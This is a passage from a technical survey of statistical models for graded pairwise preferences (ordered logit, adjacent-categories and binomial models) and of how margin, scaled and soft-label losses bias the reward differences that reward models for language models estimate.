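the observed score minus the expected score. Chess players know this rule from the Elo system, which changes a player's rating in proportion to the result minus the expected result. Szczecinski (2022), in *G-Elo*, used it to extend Elo ratings to margins of victory in football. He chose the adjacent-categories model because the cumulative model does not lead to such a simple update.

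The push in the ordered logit depends only on the two thresholds around the reported grade:

s(t_lower − D) − s(D − t_upper).

The lower threshold pushes D up and the upper threshold pushes it down. The two cancel when D is halfway between them, so a "better" label in the running example pulls D towards 1.5. A label in the top grade has no upper threshold, so it always pushes D up, though more weakly as D grows.

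To compare the families, we give the adjacent-categories model weights that match the running example when the responses are equal. A difference of 0.39 on its scale then gives response a the same 73% chance of being preferred as D = 1 does in the ordered logit. The last column therefore multiplies the adjacent-categories pushes by 0.39 to put them on roughly the same scale as the ordered logit's.

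| Grade | Ordered logit, probability | Ordered logit, push | Adjacent-categories, probability | Adjacent-categories, push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a much better | 26.9% | +0.73 | 26.7% | +0.65 |
| a better | 23.1% | +0.23 | 22.7% | +0.26 |
| a slightly better | 23.1% | −0.23 | 23.7% | −0.13 |
| b slightly better | 15.0% | −0.61 | 16.1% | −0.52 |
| b better | 7.2% | −0.83 | 7.0% | −0.91 |
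| b much better | 4.7% | −0.95 | 3.8% | −1.30 |

In both families, "a slightly better" lowers D even though it favours a, because a difference of this size should on average get a stronger grade. The Bradley-Terry loss would push D up by 0.27 for all three grades that favour a. The families differ most on "b much better". Its push never exceeds 1 in the ordered logit, but it is larger in the adjacent-categories model and keeps growing for some way as D increases further.

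Grades add the most information when the responses are far apart. If the thresholds are known, one graded judgment in the running example carries as much information about D as 1.6 win-or-lose judgments at D = 1, and 4.5 at D = 3. At D = 3, response a wins 95% of the time, so another win gives little information about the size of the difference, while knowing whether the win was "slight" or "much" gives more.

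*Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (Han, Tang and Xu, 2024) proves that maximum likelihood estimates of the scores approach the true scores as the number of items grows, provided that enough pairs are compared. The result covers the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models and the ordered logit. The paper applies a four-grade version to best-of-three tennis matches, where the grades are 2–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–2. The proof assumes that the threshold is known and that each item has a separate score. It therefore does not apply directly to a reward model, which computes every score with the same network and has to learn its thresholds.

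### Ordered logit on top of a neural network

Afsharrad and colleagues use the ordered logit with a neural reward model. The network computes D as in ordinary reward modelling, and the loss is the negative log-probability of the observed grade.

The thresholds are extra parameters, and they must stay in order. If two of them crossed, the probability of the grade between them would be negative and its logarithm would not exist. Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this by learning the logarithms of the gaps. In the symmetric version,

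t_1 = exp(α_1), t_2 = t_1 + exp(α_2), t_3 = t_2 + exp(α_3),

and the negative thresholds are mirror images. The α's can take any value, because an exponential is always positive. On a six-grade scale with a fixed threshold at zero, α_1 = α_2 = 0 would give the thresholds 1 and 2 of the running example.

Each training step updates both the network and the thresholds, but the thresholds have a learning rate a thousand times higher. A "better" label widens its own interval by raising the upper threshold and lowering the lower one, while labels from the neighbouring grades narrow it. Afsharrad and colleagues penalise large thresholds, since rewards and thresholds can otherwise grow together without limit.

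In the free version, all six thresholds of their seven-level scale can move independently. The paper justifies this by loss aversion and negativity bias, which might make annotators more cautious about strongly endorsing a response than about strongly criticising one. This argument is weak for comparisons, since strongly preferring a to b is the same judgment as strongly rejecting b in favour of a. Free thresholds make sense only if a and b have different roles, for example if a always appears first on the screen. Agresti handles such an order effect with one extra parameter that shifts all the thresholds by the same amount.

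Afsharrad and colleagues interpret level 0, the middle of the seven levels, as an annotator who finds the responses about equal or is unsure, but a zero in HelpSteer is a rounded average of several annotations. Their training and test sets for HelpSteer2 together contain 9,125 pairs, the total before the HelpSteer team removed the zeros, so they evidently still include the zeros. The two thresholds around zero therefore partly reflect disagreement among annotators and rounding, rather than the smallest difference a judge can perceive.

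Afsharrad and colleagues use a statistical model that Agresti published 34 years earlier. Agresti notes that Tutz had already used the ordered logit for paired comparisons in 1986. Afsharrad and colleagues call their method the first principled mathematical framework for using graded preferences in reward-model training. They cite the general literature on ordered data, including McCullagh's 1980 paper, but neither Agresti nor Tutz. Their contribution is to train a large neural network to compute D and to learn the thresholds along with it.

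### The all-threshold loss

Afsharrad and colleagues also test a loss that Rennie and Srebro proposed in 2005 for ordered labels in general. The all-threshold loss turns each grade into a series of yes-or-no answers, one per threshold, about whether the perceived difference was above it. In the running example, "a better" means above −2, −1, 0 and 1, but below 2. The loss for this label is

−log s(D + 2) − log s(D + 1) − log s(D) − log s(D − 1) − log s(2 − D).

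At D = 1 this comes to 1.50, against 1.47 for the ordered logit loss.

Afsharrad and colleagues present the all-threshold loss as an alternative that assumes no particular model of human behaviour. With logistic penalties, however, it is closely tied to the ordered logit, and if the ordered logit is true, both recover D. In that case, the perceived difference exceeds t_k with probability s(D − t_k), so each term of the loss is a correct two-outcome likelihood for whether the difference exceeds t_k. Averaged over many judgments, each term is smallest when the estimated D − t_k equals the true one. The true D and thresholds therefore minimise every term at once, and so minimise their sum.

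The all-threshold loss is still not the negative log-likelihood of the grade, because it treats five answers from one judgment as independent, although a perceived difference above 2 is necessarily above 1. If it were, exp(−loss) would sum to 1 over the six grades, but at D = 1 the sum is only 0.63. Treating the answers as independent also loses some precision. With known thresholds, the all-threshold loss needs about 4% more judgments than the ordered logit to estimate D equally well at D = 1, and about 23% more at D = 3.

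The all-threshold loss pushes D by the number of thresholds that the grade clears minus the expected number, which is as simple as the Elo rule. It also does not need exponentiated gaps. *Remarks on Loss Function of Threshold Method for Ordinal Regression Problem* (Yamasaki and Tanaka, 2024) proves that minimising the loss puts the thresholds in order without any constraint.

Recovering D depends on the logistic penalty. Yamasaki and Tanaka found that piecewise-linear penalties, such as the hinge loss, tend to concentrate the learned values at a few points. That may be acceptable for sorting items into grades, but a reward model needs to distinguish between differences that fall within the same grade.

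In *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014) proved that, with unlimited data and under mild conditions, both the all-threshold and the cumulative link losses lead to grade predictions with the smallest possible average error, counted in grades. This guarantee applies to predicted grades, not to D, and the main proof lets every input have its own thresholds. A reward model uses the same thresholds for all pairs, and Yamasaki and Tanaka point out that most methods with shared thresholds lose the guarantee.

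Afsharrad and colleagues' printed formula for the all-threshold loss does not match their ordered logit. For a positive grade, the ordered logit places D above the threshold with the same number, while the printed loss penalises D for being above it. As a result, "slightly better" and level 0 have the same loss, and no grade pushes D above the highest threshold. Counting a positive grade's own threshold among those that D should exceed corrects the formula. If the code follows the printed formula, their experiments may understate how well this loss works.

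### Judges with different thresholds

Everything so far assumes that all judges use the grades in the same way. Suppose that a cautious annotator has thresholds of −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, twice as far apart as in the running example. At D = 1, this annotator still prefers a 73.1% of the time, but says "much better" 4.7% of the time instead of 26.9%, and "slightly better" 46.2% instead of 23.1%. In a model with the original thresholds, each "slightly better" from this annotator would push D down from 1. With the annotator's own thresholds, the same label would leave D unchanged, because 1 is the midpoint of the interval from 0 to 2.

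The remedy is to give judge j a separate set of thresholds:

P(judge j perceives a difference above t_jk) = s(D − t_jk).

D has no index for the judge, so all judges still share the same rewards. Böckenholt and Dillon (1997), in *Modeling Within-Subject Dependencies in Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, developed models for graded comparisons in which the same person judges several pairs. As Cattelan explains, they noticed that some people use only part of the scale, and that ignoring this biases the results. Their approach can sort people into classes, each with its own thresholds and item scores. Böckenholt later used the same scores for everyone and let the thresholds depend on a person's characteristics plus a random part, which avoids estimating a full set of thresholds for someone who has judged only a few pairs.

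Repeated judgments by one person are also often related in ways that thresholds do not capture. Agresti asked 53 graduate students to compare Coke, Classic Coke and Pepsi on a five-grade scale. When he treated each student's three judgments as independent, a test for any difference between the drinks gave a p-value of about 0.02. When he allowed for dependence, the p-value rose to about 0.18, and the estimated lead of Coke over Classic Coke fell from 0.26 to 0.18. He cautions against generalising from such a small sample, but reward-model data sets also contain many judgments from each annotator, so error bars that assume independence could be too narrow.

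One compromise is to fit separate thresholds for groups of annotators, such as those of the two vendors behind HelpSteer3. On a symmetric six-grade scale, a second set of thresholds would add only two parameters.

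## Which reward differences can graded comparisons identify?

A quantity is identified if knowing the exact probability of each grade for every pair in the data set would leave only one possible value for it. Under the ordered logit, the thresholds and the reward difference D of every compared pair are identified. The level of the rewards is not identified, and their unit depends on how noisy the judges are. Real data sets have only a few judgments per pair, so the grade probabilities are not known exactly, which causes further problems.

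### The zero point and the unit

Like wins and losses, grades cannot identify the zero point of the reward, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every difference D unchanged. Cattelan fixed the zero point in the Vienna data by convention, setting Stockholm to zero. A reward model would need one such reference response for every prompt, and developers do not usually choose one.

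To see what determines the unit, multiply the judge's error by a number c. The probability of a perceived difference above t_k becomes

s((D − t_k) / c).

Doubling D, the thresholds and the noise scale c together leaves the probability of every grade unchanged, so the grades alone can't determine the scale of the rewards. The ordered logit fixes the scale by setting c = 1, which measures rewards in units of the judges' noise. A difference of 1 then means that judges prefer the better response 73% of the time. If more careful annotators made errors half as large, the same two responses would differ by 2.

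*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives an example of the same ambiguity. An annotator with skill k picks the better response with probability s(k × |D|), and the rewards of the responses to a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The share of correct labels then depends only on k × σ, and is 67.5% when this product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. The labels therefore cannot distinguish skilled annotators who compare similar responses from less skilled ones who compare very different responses.

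If two groups of annotators judge the same pairs, the ratio of their noise levels is identified, because every D estimated from one group is the same multiple of the D estimated from the other. The two vendors behind HelpSteer3 labelled different subsets, so a developer cannot tell from the grades alone whether the responses in one subset are closer in reward or its annotators are noisier. To tell these apart, the developer would have to assume that both groups place their thresholds at the same reward differences.

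### Reading D and the thresholds from the grades

Under the ordered logit, the log-odds that the perceived difference exceeds t_k are D − t_k. In the six-grade example with thresholds −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, a pair with D = 1 has log-odds of 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. Because the thresholds are symmetric around zero, the average of the five log-odds is D. Subtracting each log-odds from D then gives the thresholds. The model has three unknowns (D and the two positive thresholds), so two of the five numbers are left for checking whether it fits.

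If all five thresholds could move freely, adding the same constant to D and to every threshold would leave the grades of this pair unchanged. Afsharrad and colleagues can still estimate free thresholds because their reward model scores each response without knowing whether it comes first or second. Swapping the responses must therefore reverse the sign of D, which rules out adding a nonzero constant to it.

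### Chains of comparisons

If annotators compare a with b and b with c, the reward difference between a and c is the sum of the other two differences, even if nobody compares a with c. If no chain of comparisons connects two items, the data give no information about their difference. Cattelan gives the example of two studies of beverages, which an analyst can combine only if at least one drink appears in both. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, call the win probability between two unconnected teams "arbitrary" because every value from 0 to 1 fits the results equally well.

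Reward-model data consist mostly of small groups of responses, with no comparisons linking one group to another. Sun and colleagues note that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, so each response is compared with just one other. In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, more than 1.7 million comparisons were spread across 130 models.

Suppose a data set has 20,000 responses, each compared once, for a total of 10,000 comparisons. If a developer instead drew pairs at random, about 99,000 comparisons would be needed before chains of comparisons were likely to connect all the responses. A guarantee that every score is accurate needs far more. Han, Xu and Chen (2020) prove one in *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* for a number of comparisons that grows like n(log n)³, where n is the number of items. If the constant multiplying this formula is one half, 20,000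 items need 9.7 million comparisons.

A developer doesn't need to connect different prompts to choose between responses to the same prompt. But the developer also needs reward differences for the new responses that a chatbot constantly writes during training. No annotator has compared these with anything, so no chain of comparisons connects them to other responses.

### What the network adds

Sports analysts have the same problem with a new team, and they solve it by predicting strength from the team's characteristics. Sun and colleagues trace this approach to Springall, who in 1973 made the score in a Bradley-Terry model a weighted sum of an item's features. For responses this means

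D = w_1 × (difference in feature 1) + w_2 × (difference in feature 2) + ...

If the features are the number of factual errors and the length, only two weights have to be estimated. Ten thousand prompts with one comparison each are plenty to estimate them, and the weights then give D for any new pair of responses.

Identification depends on how the compared responses differ. A feature of the prompt, such as its topic, is the same for both responses, so it cancels out of the reward difference. If both responses in every pair are in the same language, the data cannot identify the weight on language. If the longer response always has fewer errors, and the difference in errors is proportional to the difference in length, the data identify only one combination of the two weights. A reward model could then fit every label using length alone, but it would fail when a chatbot wrote long responses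 with many errors.

A neural network replaces the weighted sum with a much more flexible function, but it relies on the same assumption that similar responses deserve similar rewards, whatever the prompt. Sun and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the network's estimated reward differences approach the true ones for most pairs as the number of comparisons grows. Their proof assumes that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and the response.

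The theorem gives little reason to trust a data set of realistic size. Its error bound shrinks as a negative power of the number of comparisons, and the exponent is close to zero when the embedding is long. For an embedding of 4,000 numbers and moderate smoothness (a smoothness constant of 4), the exponent is about −0.001, so a thousand times more data would lower the main term of the bound by less than 1%. Real reward models presumably do better because human preferences depend on far fewer than 4,000 independent qualities, but the theorem does not assume this.

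Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, but reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift also depends on the sizes of the reward differences.

### When rewards grow without limit

With unlimited judgments, every D in the ordered logit is finite. With few judgments, the likelihood may have no peak at any finite value. Cattelan gives the simplest case, a player who wins every match and therefore gets an infinite score.

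Ford found the general condition for finite estimates in the Bradley-Terry model in 1957. They exist unless the items can be split into two groups, one of which won every comparison between them. (If the groups were never compared, the differences between them are arbitrary.) Butler and Whelan illustrate the condition with four teams. Teams a and b play twice and win once each, as do c and d, and a beats c in the only other game. Every team has a win and a loss, but the likelihood is highest when a and b are infinitely stronger than c and d.

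Statisticians call this quasi-complete separation, in which the model can give some results a probability of 1 without contradicting the others. In complete separation it can do so for all of them. Butler and Whelan show that adding one parameter can turn quasi-complete separation into complete separation. Suppose that the home team won all four games within the two groups and that a beat c away. With a parameter for home advantage, the model can give all five results a probability of 1. A large neural network has billions of parameters, so it may be able to order every pair in its training set as labelled.

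Graded labels can keep reward differences finite when the thresholds are fixed. In the running example, a single "a slightly better" label makes D = 0.5 the most likely value. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this protection fails when the model learns the thresholds too. If every training pair has a D inside the interval for its grade, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss, which approaches zero as the multiplier grows.

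Consider a pair with the label "a better" and D = 1.5, halfway between the thresholds 1 and 2.

| Multiplier | Thresholds around "better" | D | Probability of "better" | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 24.5% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 | 46.2% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10 and 20 | 15 | 98.7% | 0.01 |

The multiplier makes the judges look less noisy. With a multiplier of 10, the fitted model implies that they almost never give a neighbouring grade, although the only evidence for this is that the network could fit their labels.

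This theorem extends the older results to learned thresholds. Its condition is complete separation, defined with intervals for grades instead of wins and losses. Butler and Whelan had already handled ties in the Davidson model, using conditions that Albert and Anderson derived in 1984 for logistic regression with any number of outcomes. If two annotators give the same pair different grades, no D lies inside both intervals, so complete separation fails and the loss eventually rises as the multiplier grows. Many developers keep only one label per pair or average several into one, which removes these contradictions.

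Afsharrad and colleagues report that their thresholds did keep growing in training unless they added a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The strength of this penalty then helps to set the unit of reward. To see how, take a scale with a tie option and thresholds −t and t, and a network flexible enough to give D = 0 to each of N tied pairs and a very large D to every other pair. The total loss plus the penalty is

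−N × log[s(t) − s(−t)] + 2λt².

The best threshold t is 3.9 when N is 400 times λ, and 7.8 when N is 40,000 times λ. Making the penalty λ 100 times weaker relative to N doubles the threshold, even with the same annotators. A developer who changes λ may therefore have to retune the penalty for drift in reinforcement learning.

Even with a penalty on the thresholds, there may be no finite best solution, although Afsharrad and colleagues say the penalty ensures one. The top grade has no upper threshold, so if the network can raise D for a "much better" pair without disturbing other pairs, doing so lowers the loss however small the thresholds are. Limiting those differences requires penalizing the rewards themselves or stopping training early. Cattelan describes a similar penalty, applied to the likelihood, that Mease proposed in 2003 for players who win every match. A developer could also restore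 the unit after training by multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the one number that makes a set of held-out labels most probable.

### When the estimates approach the truth

Han and colleagues showed in 2020 that maximum likelihood recovers the scores in a broad class of models, including Rao-Kupper, Davidson and both of Agresti's families for several grades. As the number of items grows, the largest error in any item's score approaches zero. This is stronger than showing that the average error is small, because a few scores could still be badly wrong when the average error is small.

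The theorem requires that the outcome depend only on D and that swapping the items mirror the probabilities. The log-probability of each outcome must also curve downwards everywhere as a function of D, so that the likelihood has a single peak. Beyond that, annotators must compare enough pairs, chosen at random, and the scores must not be too far apart. With n items, a probability p that annotators compare any given pair, and a range M between the highest and lowest scores, the error in the Rao-Kupper model is at most a constant times

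exp(2M) × √(log n / (n × p)) × log n / log(n × p).

The Davidson model has exp(M) in place of exp(2M) because the probability that a clearly better item loses or ties shrinks only like exp(−D/2), compared with exp(−D) in the Rao-Kupper model. If an item always wins, its record reveals little about how far ahead it is, so the more frequent losses or ties under the Davidson model make the difference easier to estimate. Both results treat the tie parameter as fixed.

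Simulations in the same paper show how much data this takes. Han and colleagues generated Davidson comparisons among 2,000 to 12,000 items whose scores lay within 1 of each other. With about 800 comparisons for each of 12,000 items, the largest error shrank slowly. With only eight or nine comparisons per item, finite estimates did not exist. For real tennis results, they had to remove players who had never won or never lost. Most responses in reward-model data have only one comparison each.

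In their 2024 paper on statistical inference, Han and colleagues show that the error in an item's score follows a normal distribution in large samples, which lets them put error bars on the scores. The result covers the same models, again with fixed thresholds. With balanced data, it formally requires the number of comparisons per item to grow faster than (log n)⁸, where n is the number of items, and (log n)⁸ is already about 60 million for 12,000 items. Far fewer comparisons seem to be enough in practice. In simulations with 500 items and about 80 comparisons per item, their 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time.

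Neither these theorems nor Sun and colleagues' result for win-or-lose labels covers networks that learn thresholds along with the rewards, such as Afsharrad and colleagues' reward model.

### If the link function is unknown

This all assumes that the developer knows the curve that turns D into a probability. If the curve could be any increasing function that treats a and b alike, a single win rate would show only which response is better, because a win rate of 70% could correspond to any positive D.

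A developer can learn more from several connected pairs. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, the two reward differences must be equal, whatever curve relates them to win rates. The difference between a and c is therefore twice as large. With enough items, the developer could arrange a series with equal differences between neighbours and measure every difference by counting steps.

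The economist Gérard Debreu worked out when such a scale exists in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, restates his two conditions. The quadruple condition concerns any four items: people choose a over b at least as often as a′ over b′ exactly when they choose a over a′ at least as often as b over b′. This must hold if choices depend on differences, since

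r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(a′) − r(b′) rearranges to r(a) − r(a′) ≥ r(b) − r(b′).

The solvability condition requires that the items leave no gaps. For example, if a beats one item more than 60% of the time and another less than 60%, there must be an item that it beats exactly 60% of the time. Under both conditions, the items can be given scores such that a higher choice probability always means a larger score difference.

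Ryan also constructs a case in which this fails. The win rate rises with the reward difference until it reaches 75% and then stays there, so larger differences cannot be distinguished. Real win rates flatten similarly near 100%, where a developer would need a very large number of judgments to tell one large difference from another.

Grades make the ladder much easier to build, because each threshold works like a ruler of fixed length. The Vienna data happen to contain a neat example. Of 303 students, 203 preferred Paris to Stockholm. When the choice was between Milan and Stockholm, 157 preferred Milan and 46 had no preference, which also makes 203. With a link function F and a tie threshold t, the two shares are

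F(Paris − Stockholm − t) and F(Milan − Stockholm + t).

Equal shares mean equal values inside the brackets, so Paris is ahead of Milan by 2t, apart from sampling error. This conclusion needs no assumption about the shape of F. It agrees well with the estimates from Cattelan's normal curve, where Paris is 0.325 ahead of Milan and 2t is 0.306. Win-or-lose labels would not allow this measurement because they have no t.

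Econometricians use the same idea for ordered answers in general. Klein and Sherman (2002), in *Shift Restrictions and Semiparametric Estimation in Ordered Response Models*, show that the thresholds are identified up to location and scale if the errors are independent of the explanatory variables. Liu and Yu (2022), in *Simple Semiparametric Estimation of Ordered Response Models*, explain the argument using the case of three grades and a score that is a weighted sum of features. The share of answers in the lowest grade, plotted against the score, traces out the unknown curve. The share in the two lowest grades traces out the same curve, shifted sideways by the distance between the thresholds, so measuring the shift gives that distance.

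Liu and Yu still have to fix the unit by convention, so they set one of the weights to 1. They also require that at least one feature vary continuously, that no feature be a fixed combination of the others, and that the scores cover the whole range of the errors. The last requirement is hard to meet in reward modelling because annotators mostly see pairs of similar quality.

Having several thresholds also helps identify the link function. If every D in a data set lies between −1 and 1, win-or-lose labels identify the function only over that range, where a logistic curve rises from 27% to 73%. Adding thresholds at −2 and 2 extends the range to between −3 and 3, where the curve rises from 5% to 95%. The wider range makes it easier to distinguish a logistic curve from a normal one, because the two differ most in the tails.

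A developer can also use the grades to test whether the curve is logistic without knowing any D. In the running example, the log-odds of "a is better by any amount" exceed the log-odds of "a much better" by exactly 2 for every pair. If the true curve were a cumulative normal, stretched by a factor of 1.7 to match the logistic, the gap would be 2.0 for a pair that a wins half the time and 2.7 for a pair that a wins 99% of the time.

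All these methods assume that the noise is the same for every pair. Ryan notes that people rarely choose an option that is obviously worse in some respect and better in none, even when the difference in value must be small. If two responses are identical except that one has a spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the one without it. Neither leaving the link function unknown nor adding thresholds can turn that win rate into the right reward difference.

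### How much a grade is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely a label can locate D. Take the push from the previous section, which is the slope of the label's log-probability with respect to D, square it, and average over the labels that judges might give:

I(D) = sum of P(grade k) × (push of grade k)² over all grades k.

After n independent judgments of the same pair, the standard error of the best estimate is about 1/√(n × I(D)). If each label carries twice the information, half as many judgments give the same precision. Han and colleagues use the same quantity for their error bars, approximating the variance of an item's score as 1 divided by the total information in its comparisons.

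For a win-or-lose label, the formula gives s(D) × (1 − s(D)), which is 0.25 at D = 0. For the six grades with known thresholds, the two directions contribute equally at D = 0, so

I(0) = 2 × (0.119 × 0.881² + 0.150 × 0.612² + 0.231 × 0.231²) = 0.322.

One graded label is therefore worth 1.29 win-or-lose labels. The table gives the same calculation for larger differences and adds the Rao-Kupper model, with its threshold set so that equal responses tie half the time.

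| D | Win or lose | Win, lose or tie | Six grades | Win-or-lose labels per six-grade label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.322 | 1.29 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.273 | 0.317 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.286 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.113 | 0.202 | 4.47 |

With 100 judgments of a pair at D = 2, the standard error of the estimated D is 0.31 for win-or-lose labels and 0.19 for grades. Adding just a tie option to win-or-lose labels almost doubles the information at this difference.

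Finer scales can add only a limited amount of information. If judges could report the exact difference they perceived, the information would be 1/3 at every D, because the logistic noise would remain. Six grades provide 97% of this at D = 0 but only 61% at D = 3, where most judgments fall in the top grade. An additional grade above "much better" would therefore be more useful than finer distinctions between nearly equal responses.

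These figures depend on knowing the thresholds. If a developer estimated them from the same pair, a graded label at D = 2 would be worth about 1.2 win-or-lose labels instead of 2.7, because a high share of "much better" could mean either a large D or a low threshold. A reward model that shares its thresholds across thousands of pairs avoids most of this loss. Giving each annotator separate thresholds reintroduces some of the loss, especially for annotators who have judged few pairs.

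The information values also matter for choosing which pairs to label. Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses to different prompts, and prove that under fairly general conditions such pairs differ more in reward on average, so annotators label more of them correctly. But correct labels can still be uninformative about the size of the difference. As D rises from 0 to 2, the share of correct win-or-lose labels rises from 50% to 88%, while the information about D falls by 58%. With six grades the information falls by only 11%, so a developer who collects grades can include pairs with large reward differences and lose much less information.

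## Do the hand-adjusted losses recover the true reward differences?

Hand-adjusted losses recover the order of two responses but usually not the size of their reward difference, D. Developers have adjusted the Bradley-Terry loss by hand in three ways: the margin loss subtracts an amount from D, the scaled loss multiplies the loss by a weight, and the soft-label loss replaces the win with a probability. Suppose annotators follow the ordered logit with six grades and thresholds at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and there are unlimited labels for a pair whose true D is 1. The margin loss then gives an estimate of 1.86, the scaled loss 1.24 and the soft-label loss 0.69. The plain Bradley-Terry loss, which ignores the grade, gives 1.00.

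| Loss | Formula for a label that favours a | Typical settings, strongest grade first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin | −log s(D − m) | m = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | −m × log s(D) | m = 3, 2, 1 |
| Soft-label | −p × log s(D) − (1 − p) × log s(−D) | p = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

Afsharrad and colleagues rightly object that developers must retune the numbers in these losses whenever the grading scale changes. They also object that none of the losses rests on a model of how people assign grades. That is overstated, because one version of the soft-label loss is an exact likelihood, and the margin loss is a likelihood with a part missing.

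### The margin loss

Meta introduced the margin loss for Llama 2 so that the reward model would score responses further apart when annotators saw a bigger difference between them. Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a smaller set of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Lambert describes a variant in which annotators rate each response separately and the margin is the difference between the ratings, so a preferred response rated 5 and another rated 2 give a margin of 3.

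The margins correspond to thresholds in the ordered logit. In the six-grade example, the probability of "a better" is s(D − 1) − s(D − 2). The margin loss with m = 1 uses only the first term, which is the probability of "a better" or anything stronger. Because this loss omits the upper threshold, no label in favour of a ever lowers D. At D = 1, a "slightly better" label pushes D down in the ordered logit (−0.23) but up under the margin loss with margins of 0, 1 and 2 (+0.27). The push from "better" is +0.23 in the ordered logit and +0.50 under the margin loss. The push from "much better" is the same under both, because that grade has no upper threshold.

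The missing terms also mean that the implied probabilities do not sum to one. With Meta's four grades in each direction and D = 0, the sum is

2 × [s(0) + s(−1) + s(−2) + s(−3)] = 2 × (0.500 + 0.269 + 0.119 + 0.047) = 1.87.

A constant sum of 1.87 would be harmless, since a constant factor does not change which D is best. But the sum, Z(D), rises to 2.07 at D = 1 and approaches 4 for very large differences. Writing the loss as

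−log s(D − m) = −log[s(D − m) / Z(D)] − log Z(D)

separates it into two parts. The first is a proper negative log-likelihood, and the second is a bonus for making the two rewards differ, whichever response is ahead. The bonus has nothing to do with the annotators' answers.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) replaces the fixed steps with a continuous margin based on an estimate of how strong each preference is. Suppose this estimate is a reward difference δ, and that it changes sign when a label favours the other response. The loss is then smallest where s(estimated D − δ) = s(D), so

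estimated D = D + δ.

If the strength estimate is accurate, δ = D and the new reward model doubles every difference. Because the doubling is uniform, a developer could at least undo it by halving the rewards.

### The scaled loss

Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss alongside the HelpSteer2 preferences, using weights of 1, 2 and 3. They describe it as repeated sampling, in which a "much better" pair appears in the data three times. If the loss is read as a likelihood, one annotator's "much better" judgment in favour of a has probability s(D)³, which is the probability that three independent annotators all prefer a.

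Repeating a pair would do no harm to its estimated D if every label for that pair had the same weight. Here the weight depends on the answer. At D = 1, the labels that favour a have an average weight of 2.05, and those that favour b have an average weight of 1.62, because annotators who prefer the worse response seldom prefer it strongly. This gives an exact formula for the bias:

estimated D = D + log(average weight of labels for a / average weight of labels for b).

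At D = 1 the added term is log(2.05/1.62) = 0.24. Doubling all the weights would leave the estimate unchanged.

Wang and colleagues defend their loss by comparing its values with those of the margin loss. If the reward model puts a ahead by D = 1 and the annotator called a "much better", the margin loss (with m = 3) is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that such a high loss on a correct prediction could move the reward model away from it. That seems mistaken for the pair itself, since training follows the slope of the loss, not its value. Both losses push D further up here, with slopes of magnitude 0.88 and 0.81.

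The two losses do differ when the reward model confidently disagrees with the label. If the model scores a 3 below b and the annotator called a "much better", the gradient's magnitude is 1.00 under the margin loss and 2.86 under the scaled loss. The larger gradient helps if the annotator was right and hurts if the annotator clicked the wrong end of the scale. Wang and colleagues expect the scaled loss to be robust to annotation errors, because most errors occur among slight preferences, which have the lowest weight. The six-grade example supports this premise, since at D = 1, 39% of the "slightly better" labels favour the worse response, compared with 15% of the "much better" labels. However, the scaled loss gives each of those rarer "much better" errors three times the weight.

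### The soft-label loss

Apple's 2024 report on the language models behind Apple Intelligence describes a reward model trained with soft labels. The labels were meant to make the Bradley-Terry probability of the preferred response higher when annotators called it "significantly better" than when they called it "negligibly better". Apple set the target probabilities by hand to 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

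The loss for a single label is smallest where s(D) = p, so each target p sets a target for D. For Apple's four grades, these targets are 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. The best D for a single label is therefore finite, whereas under the margin and scaled losses it is infinite.

Apple also had annotators grade each response on its own for instruction following, truthfulness, harmlessness and length. It trained extra outputs of the same network to predict these grades, to improve the network's internal representation of a response. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a similar combination for the next generation of models.

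To find the probability model behind soft labels, take six grades with evenly spaced labels of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, where 1 stands for "a much better". Write the label as j/5, with j from 0 to 5, and multiply the loss by five, which does not change the best D:

−j × log s(D) − (5 − j) × log s(−D) = −log[s(D)^j × s(−D)^(5−j)].

The expression in brackets is the probability that five independent judges vote in one particular way, with j of them choosing a. Counting all the orders in which j votes can occur multiplies it by 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 or 1. These factors do not depend on D, so the soft-label loss leads to the same estimate as the binomial likelihood

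P(grade j) = (number of orders) × s(D)^j × s(−D)^(5−j).

In this model, a single annotator behaves like a panel of five Bradley-Terry judges and reports how many of them preferred *a*. "Slightly better" is a 3–2 vote and "much better" is unanimous. Counting a tie as half a win corresponds to the same model with two judges.

The binomial model belongs to the adjacent-categories family, with weights 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1. Anyone who uses soft labels therefore chooses the scores explicitly but also adopts these weights without stating them. Szczecinski makes the same criticism of ordinary Elo ratings, where counting a draw as half a point implies that evenly matched players draw 50% of their games.

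The implicit assumption can be far from how people grade. On the seven-grade typewriter-ribbon scale, evenly spaced soft labels imply a panel of six. If two ribbons were equally good, such a panel would mildly prefer a given one 23% of the time and moderately prefer it 9% of the time. The thresholds Agresti estimated for the secretaries imply 10% for mild and 22% for moderate.

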